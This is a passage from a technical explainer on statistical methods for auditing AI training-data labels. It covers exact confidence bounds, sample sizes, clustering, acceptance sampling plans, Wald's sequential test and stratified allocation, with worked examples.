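Klie and colleagues follow the common rule that the binomial is suitable when the sample is less than a tenth of the set. For the inspection plans they studied, that meant sets of more than about 5,000 labels. With smaller sets, using the binomial often leads to more checks than necessary.

### The exact interval

In the earlier example, four errors in 200 checks gave an upper bound of 4.5%. For k errors in n checks, the bound is the rate p_U that solves

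P(X ≤ k; p_U) = 0.05

At any error rate above the bound, a sample with so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound therefore falls below the true rate in at most 5% of samples, whatever the true rate is.

The two-sided exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, allows a 2.5% error probability at each end. Its lower limit, p_L, is the solution to P(X ≥ k; p_L) = 0.025. For four errors in 200 checks, the interval runs from 0.5% to 5.0%. An auditor who only needs to know that the rate is low enough can use the one-sided upper bound, which is tighter.

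For small sets, the same calculation can use the hypergeometric formula to find the largest number of wrong labels, K, that the sample doesn't rule out. Klie and colleagues released a Python package that does this. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) describes a method for two-sided intervals with the smallest possible average size and provides an R package to compute them.

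### Why the textbook formula fails

Most introductory courses teach a different interval, called the normal or Wald interval:

k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n]

The Wald formula for a 95% confidence interval assumes that sample error rates follow a symmetrical bell curve. When errors are rare, the curve is lopsided and the formula puts the upper limit too low. For four errors in 200 labels, it gives an interval from 0.1% to 3.9%. For no errors, it gives 0% to 0%, even though the full set may still contain errors. About 13% of random samples of 100 labels from a set with a 2% error rate contain no errors.

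A larger sample doesn't reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 checks, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples at this size. The upper limit for such a sample is just above 0.5% with 591 checks and just below it with 592.

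Statisticians disagree about what should replace the normal interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 test questions, averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval (a corrected version of the normal one) or a Bayesian interval over the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. Klie and colleagues accept the extra width and prefer to check slightly too many labels.

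The exact method is safer than Wilson's formula for setting an upper bound on a low error rate. Using Wilson's formula as a one-sided 95% bound, an auditor could declare the rate below 1% after checking 268 labels and finding no errors. But if the true rate is 1%, a check of 268 labels will find no errors 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

### When the checker finds no errors

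With k = 0, the equation for the upper bound has a simple solution. The chance that all n checks are clean is (1 − p)^n, so setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and the number of clean checks needed for a chosen bound is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p_U), rounded up.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor must check 299 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound after n checks with no errors is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it.

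The 299 checks are the minimum for a 1% bound, but planning for exactly 299 is often a mistake. If the true rate is 0.5%, half of what the auditor is prepared to tolerate, only 22% of samples of 299 will be clean. Allowing for some errors takes more checks. The exact binomial calculation gives these sample sizes:

| Errors found | Checks for a bound of 5% | Checks for a bound of 1% | Checks for a bound of 0.1% |
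|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,959 |

If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 1,049 labels has about a 57% chance of supporting the 1% bound, which requires five errors or fewer. A sample of 1,693 can contain up to ten errors and still support the bound, and has about a 77% chance of doing so. The auditor must choose the sample size before seeing any results. Someone who starts with 299 labels, finds an error and extends the sample to 473 has had two chances to succeed, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Formal accept-or-reject plans can reduce the number of checks.

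An auditor may want several bounds to hold at once, such as one for each of ten safety categories. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be much higher. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) addresses this by dividing the permitted 5% equally among the claims. With ten bounds, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the number of error-free checks needed for a 1% bound rises from 299 to 528 per category.

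### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

The number of errors a sample is likely to contain depends on the sample size and the error rate, and very little on how many labels remain unchecked. Under the hypergeometric formula, bounding the error rate at 1% requires checking 258 labels without finding an error in a set of 1,000, 294 in a set of 10,000, 298 in a set of 100,000 and 299 in a set of a million. The smallest set needs fewer checks because the sample covers about a quarter of it, leaving fewer unchecked labels that could contain errors.

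Checking a fixed percentage of labels is a poor rule, because a 5% sample is only 50 labels from a set of 1,000 but 50,000 from a set of a million. Dividing a dataset and bounding the error rate in each part requires many more checks. A single 1% bound on 40,000 labels takes about 300 checks that find no errors, while a separate 1% bound on each of 40 batches of 1,000 takes 258 per batch, or 10,320 in total.

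### Estimating the rate

Some auditors need to estimate the error rate, for example to compare two contractors. Klie and colleagues calculated the precision of such estimates for a batch of 1,000 labels. At a true rate of 5%, 100 checks give a margin of about ±4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 200 checks give about ±2.75. At a true rate of 10%, the margins are ±5.5 and ±3.75 points. If an auditor checks 100 labels from each of two contractors whose true rate is 5%, their estimated rates could easily be 3% and 7%.

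Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many checks. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives figures for a large population that apply directly to a 5% error rate: 93 checks for a margin of 5 points and 314 for 2.5 points. The increase is slightly less than fourfold because her method adds a few imaginary observations, which affect small samples more.

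The choice of method can affect the number of checks more than the choice of margin. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 species labels from Kenya and wanted a margin of 2 points at 95.5% confidence. Serfling's inequality required 4,154 checks. It requires so many because it makes no assumption about how the values vary, and so allows for the variance of a 50% error rate. The normal interval required 1,481, but that calculation used the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know. At this size, the exact interval would need only slightly more checks than the normal one and would still guarantee the stated confidence level.

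A margin of error fixed in percentage points is of little use when errors are very rare, since a margin of 2 points is 20 times a rate of 0.1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin relative to the rate. In its simulations of a one-in-a-million event, a margin of half the rate required about 16 to 18 million observations, enough to expect 16 to 18 events. By the same arithmetic, an error rate of 1% would require checking about 1,600 to 1,800 labels.

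### Labels from the same annotator or conversation

A simple random sample from a fixed set of labels doesn't require the errors to be independent. The hypergeometric formula counts possible samples, so it would hold even if one annotator had made every error. Klie and colleagues list independent errors among the assumptions of their method, because an annotator who misunderstands a rule will probably break it many times, and several labels on one conversation may share a mistake.

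Standard errors need to be adjusted for clustering when the auditor first draws annotators or conversations and then checks several labels from each, because the sample leaves out whole clusters (Abadie and Athey 2017, *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*). The adjustment is also necessary when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about future labels from other annotators, because the sampled annotators then represent people outside the sample.

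Auditors may still choose to sample in clusters because it saves work. A checker who has read a long conversation can judge five labels on it almost as quickly as one. The cost in precision is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of checks per cluster and ρ is the within-cluster correlation, the share of total variation that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, labels from one annotator are no more alike than labels from different annotators. If ρ is 1, each annotator's labels are either all right or all wrong, so checking more than one label per annotator adds no information.

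Suppose the auditor draws 30 annotators and checks 20 labels from each, with a within-annotator correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 600 checks are equivalent to about 600/2.9 = 207 independent ones. Checking 10 labels from each of 60 annotators would raise this to 316, and checking two from each of 300 would raise it to 545. With only 30 annotators, the equivalent number could not exceed 30/0.1 = 300, however many labels the auditor checked.

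Drawing labels directly from the full list is usually best. Where that is impractical, the auditor should draw many clusters, such as annotators, and check a few labels in each. An annotator's chance of selection should be proportional to the number of labels they produced, and the auditor should check the same number from each annotator selected. Every label then has the same chance of entering the sample. Drawing annotators with equal probability would give too much weight to those who labelled little, and the auditor would have to correct for this.

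To compute the interval, the auditor uses the effective sample size in place of n and keeps the observed error rate. Anglin recommends reducing the effective sample size further when there are few clusters, because they give only a rough estimate of how much clusters differ. With 30 annotators, this lowers it from 207 to about 190. If the checker found 12 errors in the 600 labels, the error rate is 2% and the uncorrected exact upper bound is 3.2%. The corrected calculation treats this as 3.8 errors in 190 checks and gives an upper bound of about 4.6%. Software can do this calculation with a fractional number of errors.

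Anglin tested these corrections on simulated texts, with about 30 texts from each of 20 people and a correlation of about 0.1. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone, and 94.7% with both corrections. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gave intervals that contained the true value only 91.7% of the time when it resampled people and kept all their texts, and 94.7% when it also resampled texts within each person.

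Clean samples are harder to handle because, without any errors, they can't show whether errors cluster. The US National Center for Health Statistics uses exact intervals with an effective sample size for its surveys. When a survey finds no events, the center uses the actual sample size instead and has a statistician review the estimate (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). For 600 clean checks on 30 annotators, using the actual sample size would give a bound of 0.5%. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the bound to 1.4%, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to 9.5%, because the sample would then amount to 30 observations. An auditor should therefore take the correlation from earlier audits of similar labels, or assume a cautious value, and report it with the bound.

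Good estimates of the within-rater correlation are hard to find for preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets don't reliably identify the rater, so nobody can calculate the correlation from them. They also suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, in which case raters who share a shift or workplace would form a cluster too. They propose to test this hypothesis but don't estimate the size of the effect.

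### How a sample stops being random

All these bounds depend on how the auditor chose the labels. The most obvious failure is a convenience sample, such as the first 300 rows of a file. Those rows may come from the project's first week, when annotators were still learning the rules, or from one easy topic. The problem is worse when a contractor chooses which labels to submit for inspection. Lists from flagging methods are also unsuitable because they are designed to contain more errors than the rest of the set.

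Missing records are easy to overlook, but they can raise the bound on the error rate. Suppose that 2,000 of 40,000 labels can't be checked because someone deleted the conversations. If a sample of 299 from the other 38,000 contains no errors, the auditor can bound the error rate of that group at 1%. But if the 2,000 labels were all wrong, the rate for the whole set could be almost 6%. The auditor can report that worst case or limit the claim to the labels that could be checked.

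Checkers can cause the same problem by skipping hard cases, whose labels are more likely to be wrong. If a checker skips 15 of 300 labels and finds the other 285 correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.0% if the skipped labels are ignored and about 7.6% if they are all counted as errors. The auditor should send the skipped labels to a second checker, because replacing them with easier ones would hide the problem.

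Redrawing after a bad result breaks the guarantee even if every draw is random. A large set with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 299 clean checks. If the contractor may ask for a new sample after each failure, up to five samples in all, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 22%. An auditor can allow five attempts by dividing the 5% among them in advance, 1% each, which raises the requirement to 459 clean checks per attempt. Stopping as soon as the results look good creates a similar problem, unless the method accounts for repeated looks at the results. A fresh sample is legitimate if the contractor corrects the whole set after a failure, but repairing only the errors the checker found leaves the unchecked labels as they were.

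## How can a batch be accepted or rejected with fewer checks?

A developer who receives a batch of labels often only has to decide whether to use it or send it back. Acceptance sampling makes that decision from a sample without estimating the error rate precisely. A plan with a fixed sample size needs 390 checks to tell a batch with 1% errors from one with 3%. A sequential test, which evaluates the evidence after every label and stops once it is clear, needs a little over 200 on average at either error rate.

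### From telephone parts to data

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig drew up the first widely used sampling tables at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the US military developed its own schemes during the Second World War because it couldn't inspect every munition. Those schemes became the military standard MIL-STD-105, which suppliers around the world adopted. Abraham Wald published the theory of sequential testing in 1947.

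The Army stopped supporting its standard in 1995, and civilian versions replaced it. The international version is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), came out in January. The last military edition, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), already covered more than hardware and listed "data or records" among the things it could be applied to.

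Klie and colleagues studied the method for data annotation in 2024 and believe they were the first to do so. Vendors now sell something similar. DataForce's *Introducing QC Sampling for AI Training Data Quality* advertises a tool that takes a confidence level, a margin of error and a quality threshold, draws a random sample of tasks and returns a pass or a fail. A buyer can't work out from those three settings how often the tool would fail a good batch, which is one of the two risks that a conventional plan has to specify.

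### The two rates and the two risks

A single plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The checker examines n labels drawn at random, and the auditor accepts the batch if at most c of them are wrong. For a large batch with error rate p, the chance of acceptance is

P_accept(p) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of accepting a batch as a function of its error rate, p. Checking every label would make the curve drop vertically at the error limit, since the plan would accept every batch below the limit and reject every batch above it. When only a sample is checked, the curve falls gradually, and making it steeper requires more checks.

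The auditor fixes the slope by choosing two points on it. At the acceptable rate p_a, a batch should almost always pass, and the chance that it fails anyway is the producer's risk, α. At the rejectable rate p_r, a batch should almost always fail, and the chance that it passes anyway is the consumer's risk, β. Industry usually sets α at 5% and β at 10%. The plan then has to satisfy

P_accept(p_a) ≥ 1 − α and P_accept(p_r) ≤ β

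No simple formula solves these conditions for n and c, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* points out, but a short search does. Klie and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest n at which a batch at the acceptable rate still passes with probability 1 − α or more.
3. Find the smallest n at which a batch at the rejectable rate passes with probability β or less.
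4. If the second number is no larger than the first, use it as the sample size. Otherwise raise c by one and repeat.

Take an acceptable rate of 1%, a rejectable rate of 3% and the usual risks of 5% and 10%. For a large batch, the search runs like this:

| Errors allowed (c) | Most checks that still protect a 1% batch | Fewest checks that catch a 3% batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 76 |
| 1 | 35 | 129 |
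| … | … | … |
| 6 | 329 | 349 |
| 7 | 399 | 390 |

The smallest error limit that can meet both requirements is c = 7, so the plan is to check 390 labels and accept the batch if no more than seven are wrong. A batch passes 95.5% of the time if 1% of its labels are wrong, 48% if 2% are wrong, 10.0% if 3% are wrong and 1.1% if 4% are wrong.

A plan that allows no errors rejects many good batches, as with the 299 clean checks in the previous section. With 76 checks, it would reject a batch with 3% errors as reliably as the 390-check plan, but it would accept a batch with 1% errors only 47% of the time. The US Department of Defense adopted zero-error plans in a separate standard in 1996, reasoning that suppliers who continually improve their processes shouldn't want a plan that tolerates defects. These plans suit a buyer whose contractors have error rates far below the rejectable rate.

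For smaller batches, the hypergeometric formula from the previous section replaces the binomial and can substantially reduce the number of checks. In a batch of 1,000, the same rates and risks require 286 checks with c = 5.

### What acceptance means

The consumer's risk is the chance that the plan accepts a batch whose error rate is exactly the rejectable rate. Worse batches are less likely to pass. This risk is easily confused with the chance that an accepted batch is bad, which the plan alone can't determine because it also depends on the error rates of the batches the contractor tends to deliver. Klie and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below p_a "with a chance of β".

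Suppose every batch has an error rate of either 1% (good) or 3% (bad). The plan above accepts most of the good batches and, with a consumer's risk of 10%, accepts 10% of the bad ones. If one batch in ten is bad, only about 1% of the accepted batches will be bad, but if nine in ten are bad, about 48% will be, even though the consumer's risk is the same.

An auditor who accepts a batch under this plan can claim 90% confidence that its error rate is below 3%, the kind of statement the previous section described. Seven errors in 390 checks give a one-sided exact upper bound of just under 3% at that confidence level, and fewer errors give a smaller upper bound. The confidence level is 100% minus the consumer's risk, so 95% confidence requires a consumer's risk of 5%. If the producer's risk is also 5%, the plan needs 521 checks with c = 9.

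Acceptance doesn't give comparable assurance that a batch meets the acceptable rate. A batch with 2% errors, twice the acceptable rate, passes almost half the time. The range between the two rates is called the indifference zone because the buyer is assumed not to mind much whether batches in it are accepted or rejected. A buyer who does mind has to set the rates closer together, which requires more checks.

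### Stopping once the result is certain

The simplest way to reduce checking is to stop at the eighth error, since the batch will then fail whatever the remaining labels look like. This doesn't change the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one. Under the 390-check plan, it reduces the average to about 260 checks when the true error rate is 3%. Good batches still take 387 checks on average, because the checker can't confirm that there are seven or fewer errors until the sample is nearly finished.

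Double sampling also lets the auditor accept good batches early. The checker examines a first sample, and the auditor accepts the batch if it has few errors, rejects it if it has many, and draws a second sample only if the result is in between. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 5% error rate in a batch of 1,000 labels. In the single plan, the checker examines 134 labels and the auditor accepts the batch if there are at most three errors. In the double plan, the checker examines 88 labels, and the auditor accepts the batch if there is at most one error and rejects it if there are four or more. If there are two or three, the checker examines another 88, and the auditor accepts the batch if the two samples have at most four errors in total. Both plans pass a batch with 5% errors 7.8% of the time, but the double plan passes a batch with 1%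 errors slightly more often, 98.1% of the time instead of 96.6%.

The average sample number of a double plan is

n₁ + n₂ × (probability that the first sample is inconclusive)

which works out at about 106 checks for a 1% batch and 113 for a 5% batch. A batch that needs both samples takes 176, more than the single plan, so whoever schedules the checkers has to allow for that. The chapter also warns that double sampling is impractical when results take days to arrive. An expert panel that meets once a week to settle disputed labels would have the same trouble.

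### Wald's sequential test

After checking each label, an auditor using Wald's test calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the error rate were 3% than if it were 1%. Each wrong label multiplies this ratio by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each correct one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The auditor accepts the batch when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects it when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α. With risks of α = 5% and β = 10%, those limits are 0.105 and 18.

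Taking logarithms turns the limits into two parallel straight lines on a chart of errors against checks, in the form that Accendo Reliability, an engineering site, gives for factory use:

g = ln[p_r(1 − p_a) / (p_a(1 − p_r))] = 1.119

slope s = ln[(1 − p_a)/(1 − p_r)] / g = 0.01824

h₁ = ln[(1 − α)/β] / g = 2.012

h₂ = ln[(1 − β)/α] / g = 2.583

After m checks, the auditor accepts if the number of errors is at or below 0.01824m − 2.012 and rejects if it is at or above 0.01824m + 2.583. Between the lines, checking continues. In whole numbers, the lines amount to a short table that a checker could keep on a card:

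| Errors so far | Accept on reaching this many checks | Reject if the latest error came by this check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | – |
| 1 | 166 | – |
| 2 | 220 | – |
| 3 | 275 | 22 |
| 4 | 330 | 77 |
| 5 | 385 | 132 |
| 6 | 440 | 187 |
| 7 | 495 | 242 |

A batch can be accepted after 111 checks at the earliest, if none of them finds an error. Each error found postpones acceptance by about 55 checks, and three errors in a row at the start are enough to reject the batch.

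Wald's formula for the average sample number divides the average height at which the test stops, relative to a line of slope s through the origin, by the average drift per check:

at 1%: (0.95 × 2.012 − 0.05 × 2.583) / (0.01824 − 0.01) ≈ 216

at 3%: (0.90 × 2.583 − 0.10 × 2.012) / (0.03 − 0.01824) ≈ 181

These figures are a little low. The formula assumes that the test stops exactly on a line, but errors come in whole numbers, so the count usually jumps past the rejection line. Working through the table above step by step gives averages of about 225 checks at 1% and 208 at 3%. The overshoot also lowers the producer's risk to about 3.5%, while the consumer's risk stays close to the planned 10%.

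| True error rate | Single plan | Single plan, stopped at the eighth error | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 390 | 387 | about 225 |
| 2% | 390 | 340 | about 325 |
| 3% | 390 | 260 | about 208 |

The reduction in checks is greatest when the error rate is outside the indifference zone. A batch with no errors takes 111 checks, and one with 10% errors takes a few dozen. At a 2% error rate, where the evidence favours neither acceptance nor rejection, the average rises to about 325, and more than a quarter of audits are still undecided after 385 checks.

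Auditors therefore need a cut-off. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying its acceptance number. They reason that the guarantees still hold because the test has by then turned into the single plan. In the worked example, however, if the auditor keeps Wald's lines but stops at 390 checks or at the eighth error, the consumer's risk rises from 10% to 13.4%, while the producer's risk is 5.0%. The combined test accepts some batches that one of the two rules alone would have rejected. For example, it accepts a batch after 111 clean labels, even if the full 390 checks would have shown ten errors and led the single plan to reject it. For large batches, the same researchers set the cut-off at three times the single plan's sample size, which would be 1,170 checks here. A limit that late has almost no effect on the risks, but it makes the number of checks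 somewhat less predictable.

The checker must also take the labels in the random order the auditor drew them. If several experts work in parallel and the auditor counts verdicts as they come in, verdicts on the easy labels will arrive first, and the auditor may accept the batch before anyone has finished the hard ones. A guide to the formal standard, BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, says the plans are meant mainly for a continuing process, but allows them for an isolated batch if it is large and its expected error rate is well below 10%. Most label batches meet both conditions.

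To use Wald's lines, an auditor must choose in advance an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. The test then ends with the batch accepted or rejected. An auditor who wants to stop at any time and still report a valid interval for the error rate needs a confidence sequence, which a later section covers.

### How much the method saves on real datasets

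Klie and colleagues compared these methods with confidence intervals under two sets of requirements for a batch of 1,000. The strict setting had an acceptable rate of 1%, a rejectable rate of 3%, a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The relaxed setting had rates of 2% and 5% and risks of 5% and 20%. The confidence intervals had a margin of 1 percentage point in the strict setting and 2 in the relaxed one. They nearly always needed the most checks. Sequential sampling with a cut-off needed the fewest, about half as many, which is the source of the paper's headline saving of up to 50%.

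The comparison is less direct than the paper's phrase "the same statistical guarantees" suggests. Estimating an error rate with a margin of 1 point, whatever the rate is, is harder than distinguishing 1% from 3%. A wider margin would have reduced the saving.

The single-sampling plans printed in the paper don't match its stated settings either. For the strict setting, the paper gives 428 checks with c = 8. Recomputed for a batch of 1,000, that plan has a consumer's risk of 5%, half the stated 10%, and 360 checks with c = 7 would have been enough. For the relaxed setting, it gives 425 checks with c = 8, which can't be right. A batch at the acceptable error rate of 2% would contain 20 errors, and the sample would catch 8.5 of them on average, so the plan would reject the batch about half the time. The figure is probably a slip for 245. With 245 checks the plan works, but its consumer's risk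 is again half the stated level (10% instead of 20%), and 175 checks with c = 6 would meet the stated risks. The paper therefore overstates how many checks single sampling needs to meet its requirements.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulated audits on each of two datasets whose errors earlier studies had counted. In CoNLL-2003, where annotators marked names of people, places and organisations, 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.4%) contained an error. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 499 of 24,799 labels (2.0%) were wrong. The average numbers of checks were:

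| Method | CoNLL-2003, strict | CoNLL-2003, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan, samples always finished | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double plan, second sample stopped early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential test | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential test with cut-off | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 803–1,389 | 288–443 | 992–1,993 | 260–501 |

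Each confidence interval has two sample sizes because the auditor must guess the error rate before calculating how many labels to check. The smaller sample size assumes the acceptable error rate, and the larger assumes the rejectable rate.

CoNLL-2003's error rate is far above both rejectable rates, so nearly every audit rejected it. The sequential test did so after about 92 checks, compared with 585 for the strict single plan. Under the strict setting, IMDB's error rate is in the middle of the indifference zone, so audits accepted it about as often as they rejected it, and even the best method took 462 checks to reach a verdict.

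Under the relaxed setting, IMDB's error rate is almost exactly the acceptable rate, and most audits accepted it. Whether an audit saved checks depended entirely on the method. A single sampling plan took 305 checks, more than the 260 needed for a confidence interval when the planner had guessed the error rate correctly. The sequential test took 155 checks with a cut-off and 620 without one. The 155 is close to what theory predicts, but the 620 looks like an error in the software or the simulation, since Wald's formula gives at most about 165 for a batch at the acceptable rate.

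All of these are simulations on finished datasets. The researchers say the method still needs a trial in a live annotation project, particularly to find out how often real batches fall in the indifference zone.

### What happens to rejected batches

Rejecting a batch improves the data only if someone then acts on the rejection. Klie and colleagues list retraining the annotators, revising the guidelines and relabelling the batch as possible responses. The classic industrial method is to check every label in the rejected batch and correct the wrong ones, so that auditors can calculate the overall quality of all the labels that leave the audit.

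If all batches arrive with error rate p, the accepted ones keep nearly all their errors and the rejected ones end up with none. The average error rate after the audit, called the average outgoing quality, is

P_accept(p) × p × (N − n)/N

and the average number of checks per batch is

n + (1 − P_accept(p)) × (N − n)

For batches of 40,000 labels under the plan with 390 checks and c = 7, these formulas give:

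| Error rate on arrival | Batches accepted | Average checks per batch | Average error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | 2,200 | 0.95% |
| 1.5% | 76.6% | 9,700 | 1.14% |
| 2% | 48.0% | 21,000 | 0.95% |
| 3% | 10.0% | 36,000 | 0.30% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 39,500 | 0.05% |

The outgoing error rate peaks at about 1.14%, when batches arrive with 1.5% errors. It falls for worse batches because the audit catches and repairs most of them. A developer who follows this procedure on every batch can therefore expect a long-run average error rate of at most about 1.1%, whatever the contractor delivers. An individual accepted batch may still have 3% errors, because it keeps the error rate it came with.

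The guarantee also depends on checkers finding every error in a fully checked batch, and human checkers miss some. If they miss a fifth of the errors, a rejected batch that arrived with a 4% error rate still has a 0.8% error rate after correction.

The table shows that even when every batch is at the acceptable rate, fully checking the few rejected ones accounts for more than four-fifths of the work. At a 2% error rate, the developer pays experts to check half the data. Dodge and Romig's tables list the plans that minimise total checking, including checks of rejected batches, for a supplier whose usual error rate is known. With labels, returning a rejected batch to the contractor is often cheaper, and the contractor, who can prevent the errors, bears the cost. The developer then has to audit the resubmitted batch as a new one.

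### Adjusting the checks to a contractor's record

A contractor who delivers every week builds up a record, and a sensible buyer checks a good one less. The published standards turn this into fixed rules. Under the 1989 military standard, inspection starts at a normal level, and the rules for changing it are:

- Normal to tightened: two batches out of any five or fewer in a row have failed.
- Tightened to normal: five batches in a row have passed.
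- Normal to reduced: the last ten batches have all passed, the total number of defects in their samples is below a tabulated limit, production is steady, and the buyer wants the change.
- Reduced to normal: a batch fails, or production becomes irregular.

If failures keep accumulating under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the supplier has dealt with the cause. Resubmitted batches don't count towards any of these totals, so a contractor can't improve its record by sending the same work twice. The Department of Defense also applied the rules separately to each class of defect. In a label audit, a run of unsafe answers marked "safe" would trigger tighter checks even if the overall error rate was acceptable.

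The 2026 edition of the international standard adds skip-lot inspection, which allows some randomly chosen batches from a supplier with a long, good record to be accepted without checks. ISO requires the supplier and the product to qualify first. It also limits the scheme to a series of batches from one producer using one process, and requires users to treat each producer or process separately. For labels, a new version of the guidelines or a new team of annotators is arguably a new process. A contractor who has qualified for reduced checks on simple toxicity labels shouldn't carry them over to medical labels.

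The switching rules matter because the individual plans in the standards are weak. *Attribute Sampling Plans* looks up the American civilian version for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 and an acceptable rate of 1.5%. Normal inspection takes 125 checks and allows five errors, tightened inspection takes the same number and allows three, and reduced inspection takes only 50. The binomial formula gives the chance of acceptance for a contractor with a steady error rate:

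| Contractor's error rate | Passes normal inspection | Passes tightened inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 98.8% | 88.0% |
| 3% | 82.6% | 48.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 12.4% |

A contractor whose labels are wrong twice as often as agreed would get five batches in six through normal inspection. The standards are designed to work over many deliveries, where the threat of repeated rejections and tighter checks gives contractors a reason to stay at or below the agreed error rate. They were not designed to protect the buyer of a single batch. The 1989 text warns of this and advises anyone inspecting an isolated batch to consult the acceptance curves and find a plan that gives the protection they want.

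Many alignment datasets are isolated batches in this sense. A developer may commission 40,000 safety labels once, train on them and never order from the same team again. For such a batch, the auditor should choose both rates and both risks and compute the plan from them, as in the 390-check example, instead of taking a plan from a table indexed only by the acceptable rate.

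## Which labels should be checked when errors are unevenly spread?

Stratified sampling divides the labels into groups, called strata, before the audit and draws a separate random sample from each. The auditor can then check some groups more heavily than others and often reach the same precision with fewer checks. The saving depends on how well the strata separate wrong labels from correct ones.

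Suppose a developer has 100,000 safety labels and can check 1,000 of them. Of the 100,000, 2,000 concern severe harm, such as weapons. Of the rest, 8,000 differ from an AI model's label and 90,000 are routine. Each label belongs to exactly one stratum, so a severe-harm label that differs from the model's counts as severe. The error rates, which the auditor doesn't know, are 10% for the severe labels, 20% for the differing ones and 1% for the routine ones. The set therefore contains 200 + 1,600 + 900 = 2,700 wrong labels, a rate of 2.7%.

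### The weighted estimate

To estimate the overall rate, the auditor calculates the error rate in each stratum's sample and weights it by the stratum's share of all the labels:

p̂ = Σ W_h × k_h/n_h, where W_h = N_h/N

Here stratum h contains N_h labels, and the checker found k_h errors among the n_h labels examined. The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h

where S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum, approximately √[p_h(1 − p_h)] for an error rate of p_h. It is largest at an error rate of 50% and falls to zero if the labels are all right or all wrong. The factor (1 − n_h/N_h) is close to 1 in this example, and the figures below leave it out.

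Only variation inside the strata enters this formula, because stratification fixes the number of disputed labels in the sample in advance. In a simple random sample, that number also varies by chance, which makes the estimate less precise.

The simplest design is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the labels. In the example, that means 900, 80 and 20 checks. The standard error is 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.51 for a simple random sample of 1,000, so proportional allocation would need about 11% fewer checks to match the simple random sample's precision.

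### Neyman's rule

The best split for estimating the overall rate comes from a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) cites as the source of the rule. Checks go to each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j

Checking one more label in a stratum reduces the variance of the estimate by about (W_h S_h/n_h)². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a check from the second to the first improves the estimate. The allocation is best when the reduction is the same in every stratum, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h.

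| Stratum | Labels | Error rate | S_h | N_h × S_h | Proportional checks | Neyman checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 1% | 0.099 | 8,955 | 900 | 702 |
| Model disagrees | 8,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 3,200 | 80 | 251 |
| Severe harm | 2,000 | 10% | 0.300 | 600 | 20 | 47 |

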